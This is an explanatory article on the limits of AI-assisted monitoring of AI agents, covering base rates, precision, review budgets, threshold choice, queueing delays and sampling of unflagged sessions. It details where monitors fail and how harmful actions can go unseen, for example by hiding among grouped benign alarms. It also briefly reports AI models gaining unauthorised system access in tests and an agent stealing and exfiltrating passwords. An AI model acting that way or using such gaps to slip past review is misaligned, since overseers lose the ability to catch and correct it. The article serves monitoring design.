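# Human review capacity and false alarm rates as limits on AI-assisted monitoring

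## How monitoring works, and why most alarms about rare events are false

In AI-assisted monitoring, automated systems, usually AI models, check what other AI systems and their users do and pass suspicious cases to people. AI companies now use it on their own internal work. Their engineers and researchers give long tasks to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and act through software by reading files, running commands and sending messages. Nobody has time to read everything these agents do, so a second model reads the records and people review what it flags.

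This arrangement is older than AI agents. Hospitals attach alarms to patients, software companies run programs that search code for faults, and security teams have used computers to search logs for intruders since around 1980. In each of these settings, real problems are rare and most of what the machine flags is harmless. How much the system catches depends on the quality of the detector, the share of its alarms that are false, and the number of people available to check them.

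### From an agent's action to a reviewer

A monitor is an automated system that scores or flags cases as possibly harmful. A case can be an agent's whole session, a single action, a code change or a patient's signal.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. In one, a user who wants to steal passwords splits the job into requests that each look innocent. The agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. After passwords come back, the agent logs in with them and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that reads this transcript scores the agent's steps for suspicion, on a scale from 1 to 10 in this benchmark, and raises an alarm when a score reaches a threshold fixed beforehand. A lower threshold brings more alarms, both correct and mistaken,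 so Pramod and colleagues treat it as the setting that matches the monitor's sensitivity to the number of false alarms people have time to review.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 summary from an AI policy research organisation, describes how human reviewers at the large AI companies then read the flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do about it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that its monitors, which are also Claude models, flag about 1% of the internal traffic they cover. Automatic filters reduce the number of flags, and researchers read on the order of 50 transcripts a week. The audit budget is the number or share of cases that people can review in a given period, and it limits how many alarms are useful.

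The catch rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor and reviewers together identify. It is lower than the share the monitor flags whenever a flagged case never reaches a reviewer or a reviewer wrongly clears it. Outsiders rarely learn the catch rate. Companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions they worry about. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

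### Blocking an action and reviewing it afterwards

In the password case, a flag at message 25 leaves time to stop the theft, but one at message 71 comes after the data have gone, when nobody can get them back.

A blocking check judges an action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The system lets plainly safe actions through, such as reading a file, and a model decides whether to allow riskier ones, such as shell commands. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, August 2026) reported that this had become Claude Code's default setting. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, the check refused 0.4% of the harmless ones. Usually no person sees such a refusal, because the agent gets an explanation and tries another approach, so the mistake leads to only one retry. The system stops the agent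 and consults the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

If 0.4% of checked actions were falsely refused and the errors were independent, a session with a hundred checked actions would have at least one false refusal about a third of the time. Anthropic says it chose the retry design because long tasks would be badly disrupted if every false refusal ended the session.

In what the companies call offline monitoring, the action runs and its record is reviewed later. This cannot prevent the act it finds, but it may allow someone to reverse the damage or stop the next attempt, so GovAI wants companies to publish the time between an attack and its detection. A false alarm also has a different effect here, because it takes up a person's attention and no agent can retry on the reviewer's behalf.

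Some systems do both. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that the company built because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. When the classifier detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm therefore ends a run needlessly and wastes somebody's time. The arithmetic below applies to all these designs, but it matters most where a person must respond to each alarm.

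### The four possible outcomes

Imagine a company whose AI agents run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, with round numbers to keep the sums easy. An average day then looks like this:

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 9 (true alarms) | about 1,000 (false alarms) | about 1,009 |
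| Monitor stays silent | 1 (missed) | about 98,990 (correctly left alone) | about 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. Reading down the columns gives two more rates. The true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases the monitor flags, here about 1,000 of 99,990, or 1%.

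A reviewer instead works along the top row, which contains the 1,009 alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%. The false alarm share is the share of alarms that are wrong, or one minus precision, here 99.1%.

So on the same day, a monitor can flag only 1% of harmless cases (its false positive rate) and still have 99% of its alarms be false (its false alarm share).

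### Deriving precision

Write b for the base rate, T for the true positive rate and F for the false positive rate, and let N be the number of cases. There are bN harmful cases, and the monitor flags a share T of them, which makes bTN true alarms. There are (1 − b)N harmless cases, and the monitor flags a share F of those, which makes (1 − b)FN false alarms. Precision is true alarms divided by all alarms. N cancels, and what remains is

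precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F).

With the base rate fixed at 0.01% and the true positive rate at 90%, everything depends on F:

| False positive rate (F) | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

To be right nine times out of ten, this monitor may flag only one harmless session in 100,000.

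Catching more of the harmful sessions barely improves precision. A monitor that flagged all 10 instead of 9, with F still at 1%, would raise it from 0.9% to 1.0%. The reason is clearer in terms of odds. The ratio of true alarms to false ones equals b/(1 − b) multiplied by T/F. In the example T/F is 90, meaning the monitor is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful session as a harmless one. But the odds that a session is harmful start at 1 to 9,999, and a factor of 90 raises them only to about 1 to 111. Raising T to 100% would improve the ratio by only a ninth, while F could fall a thousandfold, which would improve the ratio by the same factor.

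Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a monitor is useful either. A monitor that never raised an alarm would correctly classify 99.99% of these sessions, compared with 99.0% for the one in the example.

The share of all traffic that a monitor flags gives a rough check on whether an F of 1% is realistic. When nearly every case is harmless, that share is almost equal to the false positive rate. Anthropic's monitors flag 1% of traffic internally, before any filtering, so their F is probably close to 1%.

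Judging an alarm by T and F while ignoring b is called the base-rate fallacy. Published tests of monitors make it easy to commit, because researchers fill the test sets with harmful cases to have something to measure. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) checked eleven evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

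They then ran their own detectors and used the formula to calculate precision if 2% of sessions were attacked. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that attack rate, the detector's precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. If only 0.1% of sessions were attacked, its precision would fall to 0.4%.

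Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitor that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones on a benchmark called AgentDojo, giving a precision of 32% at a 2% attack rate. At the invented company, where one session in 10,000 is harmful, those rates would produce about 9 true alarms and 3,800 false ones a day. On a second benchmark, where more than a quarter of the harmless sessions were designed to be difficult, the same set-up flagged 31% of harmless sessions. The false alarm rate F evidently depends on which harmless sessions a monitor checks, so it may be higher or lower in real traffic than on a benchmark.

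The same drop in precision appears in work on ordinary failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a detector of failed runs by customer-service agents on a pool where 144 of 165 runs had failed, and its precision was 97% to 99%. With the same detector set to flag 10% of successful runs, the expected precision drops to 25% if 5% of runs fail, and to 6% if 1% do.

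*PreAct-Bench* (2026) includes the correction in its scoring. It tests whether models can predict an agent's unethical action before the agent carries it out, and it computes precision at a base rate of 8%, a figure for malicious user requests used as the nearest available proxy for misconduct by models. It counts a monitor as informative if its precision is at least 70% and it misses no more than a quarter of harmful cases. At that base rate, a monitor that misses exactly a quarter needs an F of at most about 2.8%, a far looser requirement than any in the table above. No model in the benchmark met the standard.

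### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Much confusion about monitors comes from the phrase "false positive rate", which researchers use for two different quantities. In detection theory, and in most work on AI monitors, it means F, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Anthropic uses it this way when it reports that its blocking check refuses 0.4% of benign actions. Papers on code checkers often use it for the false alarm share. A code checker, or static analyzer, is a program that looks for faults in source code without running it. Its users see a list of reports and want to know how many are wrong. F is hard even to define here, because nobody counts the harmless lines of code that the checker didn't flag.

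The false alarm share and F can be close when harmful cases are common, but confusing them is a serious mistake when harmful cases are rare. The code-checker company Coverity aimed for a false alarm share of no more than 20%. To meet that target in the running example, a monitor with 9 true alarms a day could raise only 2.25 false ones across 99,990 harmless sessions, so F would have to be about 0.002%. An engineer who read "20% false positives" as F would build a monitor that raised about 20,000 false alarms a day, almost nine thousand times as many, with a precision below 0.05%.

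Both definitions also assume that people agree on what a wrong alarm is, but an alarm can be correct and still require no action. In 2026 Anthropic found that it had run about 133 million contractor chats without its usual filters for biological weapons, and it had a Claude model search them for harmful biological content. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, where people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Many of these alarms may have been right about the content. The model flagged roughly nine chats per million, a rate as strict as the bottom row of the table requires, yet staff found no clearly concerning misuse when they read the 62 transcripts and 30 of those from red-teaming.

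An alarm is actionable if it is correct and someone needs to act on it. Google's engineers use the term "effective false positive" for a report on which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not the report is correct. By that standard, nearly every alarm in the contractor search was a false positive, including those that described the text accurately.

### Axelsson and the intrusion detectors

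Stefan Axelsson gave the first full statement of this problem for computer monitoring. He wrote about intrusion detection, in which software searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued, contrary to prevailing opinion, that false alarms rather than missed attacks set the limit on what such software could do. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), works through the argument and credits the underlying idea to earlier papers by Matthews.

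Axelsson starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease. The base rate is the same as in the running example, and the resulting probability is nearly the same.

The computer version needs more assumptions. Axelsson imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which writes about 1,000,000 log records a day. It has two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in 10 records. Grouping the records into events of 10 gives 100,000 events a day, of which 2 are intrusions. The base rate is therefore 0.002%, one fifth of the rate in the running example. One security officer, who probably has other duties, handles the alarms.

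Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000. Then 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches 70% of intrusions, which Axelsson thought more realistic, 58% are correct. If the false alarm rate, F, rises to one in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day. A diligent officer might conceivably get through that many, but at most 2 alarms in 102, or about 2%, would be real. Axelsson concluded that detectors would need an F of around one in 100,000 events.

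Axelsson compared real detectors with this standard by plotting results from three earlier studies, using the most favorable value wherever a study gave a range. Detectors that flag anything unusual had an F at least ten times higher than required. Some detectors of other kinds, including the best performer in a large evaluation for the US military, came close to the required F. However, that evaluation used simulated traffic, and export rules kept Axelsson from examining the data. For the weaker systems, somewhere between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been correct. Axelsson wrote that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could.

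The mathematics is beyond dispute, but the argument also relies on a weaker claim about how the officer behaves. Axelsson assumed that someone whose alarms are mostly false soon stops taking any of them seriously, even when there are few enough to check them all. This is known as alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly, less often or less carefully after many alarms that needed no action. Axelsson had no experiments from computer security to support the assumption and relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators lose faith well before half the alarms are false. If the only problem were workload, a second officer might be enough to handle 100 false alarms a day, but extra staff would not help much if officers stop taking alarms seriously.

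Axelsson's paper uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. It defines the term as F, but then uses it for the false alarm share when it describes a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms.

### What would weaken the argument

A higher base rate would make a larger share of alarms correct. If 1,000 of the company's 100,000 daily sessions were harmful instead of 10, the same monitor would raise 900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half its alarms would be correct. Axelsson noted that a site where intrusions made up 30% of events would have more serious problems than its detector.

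The base rate also depends on what counts as harmful. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like the break-ins mentioned above, it found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. The search was deliberately broad and covered a great deal of irrelevant material. Lesser misconduct, such as an agent deleting files without being asked, is surely far more common. A monitor that looks for all misconduct will have much better precision than one that looks only for disasters, though most of its correct alarms will be about minor misconduct.

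Another way to raise the base rate is to keep obviously safe cases away from the monitor, as Claude Code's blocking check does with file reads. If a simple rule cleared 90% of the company's harmless sessions in advance and the monitor still flagged 1% of the rest, false alarms would fall from 1,000 to 100 and precision would rise to 8%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the monitor would never have flagged most of the sessions that are easy to clear. Abbasi and colleagues' detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of plainly benign sessions but 39% of the difficult harmless ones, so removing the plainly benign sessions would raise F among those that remain.

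A company can also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, proposes waiting-time policies instead of responding to every signal. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful, and the company looks only at users whom the monitor flags in two separate sessions. If the errors were independent, a harmless user would meet that condition once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, and precision would rise from 0.9% to about 45%. The company would act later, though, and miss somewhat more harmful users. Errors are also seldom independent, because someone with an unusual but innocent way of working will set off the monitor repeatedly.

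That same regularity makes grouping alarms by cause attractive. Axelsson's calculation, like the running example, treats each alarm as a separate item of work. If 1,000 false alarms came from 50 recurring causes, such as a nightly backup job that always looks like data theft, a reviewer who saw one entry for each cause would face 50 decisions. Grouping would not change the precision per alarm, but it would make the day's work manageable.

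Grouping works differently when it changes the unit that the monitor judges. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second (2026)* tests a detector that examines each call to a model for signs that an agent is leaking information. If calls triggered it independently at a nominal rate of 5%, about 69% of episodes would contain at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because flags cluster in the same episodes. Halting each episode at its first flag would therefore stop more than half of all episodes, despite the nominal 5% rate per call. Axelsson also had to choose a unit and assumed 10 log records per event, while acknowledging that different intrusions probably require different units.

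A reviewer who dismisses a group of alarms dismisses every alarm in it, so they will miss a data theft that was grouped with the nightly backups because it resembles them.

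## How the number of reviewers limits what a monitor can catch

Grouping alarms saves reviewers some work, but they can still read only so many cases in a day. Take the invented company again, with 100,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose it employs 10 reviewers, who each spend 6 hours a day reading sessions at a pace of 3 an hour. Its audit budget is then

10 reviewers × 6 hours × 3 cases an hour = 180 cases a day,

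or 0.18% of all sessions.

The pace is the least certain of these numbers. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites test tasks on which an agent uses 100 million to 1 billion tokens (pieces of text, each a little shorter than a word), far more than anyone can read in 20 minutes. Skimming raises the review budget but presumably lowers reviewers' accuracy.

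In practice, people can review only a tiny share of the traffic. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, which at 3 an hour would take about 17 hours, less than half of one full-time job. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's internal monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months and passed about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity to people. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, the first pass flagged 9.2 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The invented company's 10 reviewers would need 140 years to read those. Anthropic used its own models to work out what had happened.

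### Why a less sensitive setting can catch more

At its original setting, the company's monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. This produces about 1,009 alarms a day, but reviewers can check only 180. If they pick alarms at random, they review 18% of them and catch about 1.6 of the 9 harmful sessions the monitor flagged.

Now suppose the company raises the threshold until the monitor flags only 0.17% of harmless sessions, and the true positive rate falls by a third, to 60%. The monitor then raises 176 alarms a day, and reviewers read all of them. They see 6 harmful sessions a day, almost four times as many as at the lower threshold, even though the monitor flags a smaller share of the harmful sessions.

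| Setting | Alarms a day | Cases reviewed | Harmful sessions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, random audit | none | 180 | 0.018 |
| T = 90%, F = 1% | about 1,009 | 180 | 1.6 |
| T = 60%, F = 0.17% | about 176 | 176 | 6 |
| T = 40%, F = 0.05% | about 54 | 54 | 4 |

While alarms fit within the review budget, the number of harmful sessions that reach a reviewer is the true positive rate times the number of harmful sessions. Once alarms exceed the budget and reviewers pick among them at random, the expected number is the budget times the precision. Lowering the threshold therefore helps until the budget is full, then hurts because a smaller share of the added alarms are harmful sessions. In the example, the strict setting produces 176 alarms with a precision of 3.4%. The looser setting adds 833 alarms, of which only 3 are harmful sessions (0.36%), and reviewers spend most of the day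 on these. The best threshold is roughly the one that fills the budget. The last row of the table shows a monitor set too strictly, which leaves 126 reviews a day unused.

Even the badly set monitor is worth having, because reviewers who read 180 random sessions a day without a monitor would find a harmful session about once every eight weeks.

All of this assumes that reviewers ignore the scores behind the alarms. If they started with the highest score and worked down, the looser threshold would do no damage, since the first 176 sessions they opened would be the same. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) evaluates its models partly by the share of laundering transactions that fall within the highest-scoring few percent, for analysts who work down a ranked queue. But alarms arrive all day. A reviewer choosing what to open at ten in the morning doesn't know what will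 come in at four, so a company that wants quick reviews still needs a threshold fixed in advance.

Hiring more reviewers brings diminishing returns. If the company doubled its team to 20 and lowered the threshold to match, reviewers would see about 6.7 harmful sessions a day instead of 6, because the added alarms are less likely to be harmful. The gain would be somewhat larger if the harmful sessions cluster among the highest-scoring of those added alarms. Seeing all 9 harmful sessions that the looser setting flags would take about 56 reviewers. A monitor that ranked sessions better could bring all 9 to the original 10 reviewers.

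These calculations assume that a reviewer judges the hundredth case of the day as well as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) instead models a reviewer who tires as an agent's safety check sends them more actions for approval. In that model too, safety is highest when well under 100% of actions go to a person.

### Comparing monitors at a fixed budget

A company choosing between two monitors should compare how many harmful sessions each one catches without flagging more sessions than its reviewers can check. Researchers often report AUROC instead, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, which averages over every possible threshold. The company in the invented example can only use thresholds with a false positive rate below about 0.18%. The other 99.8% of the curve's width dominates the average, but it covers thresholds that would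 flag too many sessions for the company's reviewers to check.

*A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), a study of software that looks for long-running intrusions, gives an extreme case. Suppose a detector ranks 200,000 computer processes by suspicion and all the attacks rank between 900th and 1,000th. Its AUROC would be above 0.995, close to perfect, but an analyst with time to review only the top 500 processes would find none of the attacks.

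The ranking of two monitors can also reverse when false alarms must be kept low. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) plots two detectors, one with the larger total area under its curve and the other better wherever the false positive rate is low enough to use. A similar reversal occurred in Pramod and colleagues' misuse benchmark, where two models each judged an agent's messages one at a time. Mistral Small 3.2 had a slightly higher AUROC than the much smaller Qwen3.5 2B, 0.877 against 0.863, but with false alarms limited to 10% of harmless transcripts, Mistral flagged 35% of the harmful ones and Qwen flagged 69%.

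Researchers in other fields with a fixed number of investigators have come to the same view. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) uses the example of a bank with a set number of fraud analysts, and recommends comparing detectors by the share of fraud they find for a given number of false alarms. In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) found that versions of AUC restricted to low false positive rates matched practitioners' needs better than the full AUC. They also reported a finding they called disturbing, that detectors can only be compared with representative examples of what they are meant to find, so changing the measure can't fix a test set whose attacks look nothing like real ones.

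Some papers report F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate into a single score. Like precision, F1 changes with the base rate, so Pramod and colleagues fix the false positive rate instead. When harm is rare, almost every flagged case is harmless, so limiting false alarms is nearly the same as limiting reviews.

The assumed limit on false alarms still matters. Pramod and colleagues allow false alarms on 10% of harmless transcripts, which at the invented company would mean about 10,000 a day. Research on monitoring AI agents commonly uses a stricter limit of 2%, which would still produce about 2,000 a day, enough to occupy 111 reviewers. A monitor that does well at 2% may do badly at 0.18%, and some monitors can't be set to a rate that low.

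### When harmless cases tie at the top score

Many AI monitors give scores on a coarse scale, such as 1 to 10, and no threshold can separate two sessions that both scored 10. If 5% of harmless sessions get the top score, any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 5%. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the saturation floor. If the floor is above the false positive rate reviewers can handle, the monitor has no usable threshold.

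The highest floors in the results come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Every transcript in that part of the benchmark contains such an instruction, which the agent ignores in the harmless ones. One monitor, run on Google's Gemma 4, rated the intent behind the whole conversation. It gave 63% of the harmless transcripts a 10 because the malicious text was there whether or not the agent obeyed. When prompted to rate only the agent's latest action, the same model flagged 99.7% of the harmful transcripts within the 10% budget.

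That first monitor was close to guessing anyway, with an AUROC of 0.52. Failures are more worrying in monitors with a high AUROC. On harmful jobs split into innocent-looking requests, a Gemma monitor whose prompt included worked examples had an AUROC of 0.907, but it gave the top score to 15% of harmless transcripts, so it had no usable threshold within the 10% false alarm budget. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta, had nearly the same AUROC, 0.913, and caught 83% of harmful transcripts within that budget. Its score was the probability it assigned to the word "unsafe", which takes many more values than a ten-point scale and produced few ties at the top.

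The problem becomes widespread at a 2% budget. Pramod and colleagues tested three main monitor designs with Gemma on both kinds of attack, and five of the six combinations had no usable threshold. The choice of budget can also affect how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, compares with other models. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, too many for the 10% budget, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them and 55% of the harmful ones. Most of the other models caught more than that at a 10% budget, but Haiku would still catch 55% at 2%. The researchers ran Haiku on only a quarter of the transcripts.

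When monitor scores tie at the edge of the review budget, reviewers can choose among the tied sessions at random, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of AI models as graders, does with tied judgments. This keeps the workload within budget, but choosing at random from a large tie is not much better than having no monitor. If 63% of harmless sessions tie for the top score along with every harmful one, a random draw from the tie finds only 1.6 times as many harmful sessions as a random draw from all traffic.

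Test sets are also too small to show whether a monitor's false alarm rate is low enough for a realistic number of reviewers. Pramod and colleagues measured false alarms for the split-up requests on 525 harmless transcripts. One false alarm in 525 is a rate of 0.19%, which is above the 0.17% that the invented company's reviewers can handle. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit, the company would have to run the monitor on about 1,800 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

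### How long an alarm waits

Even with a usable threshold, the number of alarms rarely matches the plan. Pramod and colleagues used a small sample of harmless transcripts to set thresholds that would flag 10%, then checked them on the rest. One monitor flagged 13%. Another flagged 1.3% and caught 54% of harmful transcripts, when it would have caught 86% with a threshold that flagged the full 10%. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused a harmful request before doing any harm, at thresholds meant to flag 10% of harmless traffic. A company with many such refusals would have far more alarms than it expected from its tests.

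If alarms exceed capacity every day, the backlog keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting the work that reaches human reviewers, calculates the next backlog as the current one plus new work minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. With 30% more alarms than planned, the invented company would receive about 229 a day and fall behind by 49. At its original setting, it would receive 1,009 alarms a day and fall behind by 829, so after five days the queue would hold 23 days of work.

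Alarms also wait when there is enough capacity on average, because they arrive irregularly. An hour in which no alarm comes in is lost, and reviewers can't save it for a busy hour later. For a single reviewer, if alarms arrive at random and review times vary in the standard way that queueing theory assumes (an exponential distribution), the average wait before a review starts is

wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time,

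where u is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's capacity that incoming alarms take up. At 3 cases an hour, a review takes a third of an hour. At 80% utilisation the average wait is 4 × 1/3, or about 1.3 hours. At 95% it is 19 × 1/3, or 6.3 hours. So a rise of less than a fifth in the number of alarms makes the wait almost five times as long, and as utilisation approaches 100% the wait grows without limit.

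Waits also grow when review times vary more. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI-written work as a queue in which waits depend on both the load and how much checking times vary. If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits above would halve. If a few long investigations pushed the standard deviation of review times to twice the average, the waits would be two and a half times as long, or almost 16 hours at 95% utilisation.

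Waits are much shorter when reviewers share a queue. If ten reviewers all take the next alarm from one list, the average wait is about 4 minutes at 80% utilisation and about 33 minutes at 95%. The strict threshold in the example fills 176 of 180 places, or 98%, and the average wait would settle at around 1.4 hours. Filling the review budget therefore finds the most harm, but with a longer delay.

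Reviewers' working hours may matter more than any of this. If all ten reviewers work the same 6 hours while agents run around the clock, three quarters of the alarms arrive when nobody is there and wait an average of 9 hours for the next shift to start. Staggered shifts would remove that wait, but only two or three people would be on duty at a time, so the company would lose most of the benefit of a shared queue.

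The harm a delay does depends on what the agent did. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait for review with the time in which someone can still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, a human check is too slow to count as oversight of that action. The company can then hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases, or block such actions outright. Whoever sets the threshold for review therefore needs to know how many reviewers are available, but in many organisations someone else will have that information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the age of the queue and the number of approvals per hour. Unusually, it also recommends reducing the agents' output, by slowing down or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds what reviewers can handle.

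IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor takes up to 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Any wait for a human reviewer adds to that delay.

### Which alarms to review first

When alarms have to wait, reviewers should start with those where a review is likely to prevent the most harm, which aren't always the most suspicious. Suppose one alarm has a 30% chance of being a real data theft, but the data left hours ago, and another has a 10% chance, but the agent is still running. If the potential harm is equal, and a review could prevent a tenth of it in the first case and nine tenths in the second, reviewing the second alarm would prevent three times as much harm on average.

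Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, turn this into a score. They multiply the estimated chance of an error by how easily a reviewer could fix it and how serious it is, then divide by the effort the review takes. They tested the score on 720 AI-written answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, not on agents' actions. Half the answers were correct, and half had errors the researchers planted, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. The review budget covered 20% of the answers, or 144.

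With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. However, ranking by review value selected about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct directly from the source, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk. After those corrections, 71.6% of wrong answers remained when ranking by review value and 88.1% when ranking by risk.

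This result is modest because Park and colleagues chose the values for how fixable each type of error was and used a separate but related rule to decide which errors counted as fixed. A queue that favoured fixable types was therefore always likely to score well. When they raised the inputs behind those values by 0.2, the queue's advantage disappeared. The queue also raised the severity-weighted share of error left unreviewed from 55% to 67%, because the serious errors tended to be hard to fix. In the detailed breakdown, reviewers would have seen none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

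A monitoring team that ranked alarms this way would face the same risk. Any kind of misconduct that is always slow to investigate and hard to reverse would stay at the bottom of the queue, and nobody would learn how common it is.

### Auditing what the monitor did not flag

Reviewers who read only alarms can measure the monitor's precision but not its true positive rate, because they never open the harmful sessions it missed. At the strict setting, the invented company sees 6 harmful sessions a day and can't tell whether the monitor missed 4 others or 400. Tests with synthetic attacks help, but they cover only attacks that somebody thought to write. To learn what the monitor misses in real traffic, the company has to use part of its review capacity to read randomly chosen unflagged sessions.

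Suppose reviewers set aside 20 of their 180 daily reviews for unflagged sessions. That leaves 160 reviews for 176 alarms, so they would miss an average of about half a harmful session a day if they skip alarms at random, and less if they skip those with the lowest scores. Reviewers would gain very little at first, because only 4 of the 99,824 unflagged sessions are harmful, and they would find one about every three and a half years.

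Finding nothing is informative too, if the sample is large enough. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) works out how large. To rule out m or more misses among N unflagged cases, with a probability δ of being wrong, it is enough to read about

(N / m) × ln(1/δ)

cases at random and find nothing harmful. The paper also proves that no other audit procedure can get by with far fewer reads. For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3. Ruling out 100 or more misses a day at the invented company takes about 3,000 reads, or five months at 20 a day. Ruling out 5 or more takes about 60,000, which is eight years at that pace, or eleven months if reviewers did nothing else. By then the company would have replaced its agents and probably its monitor, and the early reads would describe a system that no longer existed. Reviewers who overlook some harm push the numbers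 up further. Mohl and colleagues assume that people miss a fifth of violations, which raises the required sample by a quarter.

Lawyers faced a version of this problem when they began using software to search for relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes how they estimated "elusion", the share of unreviewed documents that were relevant. A random sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate that share to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, and lawyers became oddly fixated on that number. A sample that size is much too small for rare harm. If the invented company read 2,399 unflagged sessions and found nothing, it could still be missing about 125 harmful sessions a day.

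The same applies when reviewers sample from alarms. Going by the figures The Next Web reported, staff in Anthropic's search of contractor chats read a random sample of 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Finding nothing concerning in those 30 is reassuring, but it is compatible with as many as 34 concerning transcripts among the 378.

Measuring the true positive rate takes even more reading, because the precision of the estimate depends on how many harmful cases reviewers find. Mohl and colleagues, who built AI scanners to look for flaws in tests of AI agents, wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate what share a scanner catches. At a base rate of 10%, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. At the invented company's base rate of 0.01%, they would have to read a million, which would take the whole team 15 years.

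To save effort, Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, and weighted each transcript by the number it represented. The weighting can change the estimate substantially. For one scanner, which looked for unclear instructions about answer formats, reviewers confirmed 20 flaws, of which the scanner had flagged 14, an unweighted true positive rate of 70%. The 6 missed flaws came from a small sample of the many unflagged transcripts, so each represented many more. After weighting, the estimate was 25%, with a range from 13% to 51%. Even with this design, the researchers struggled to reach 100 confirmed flaws.

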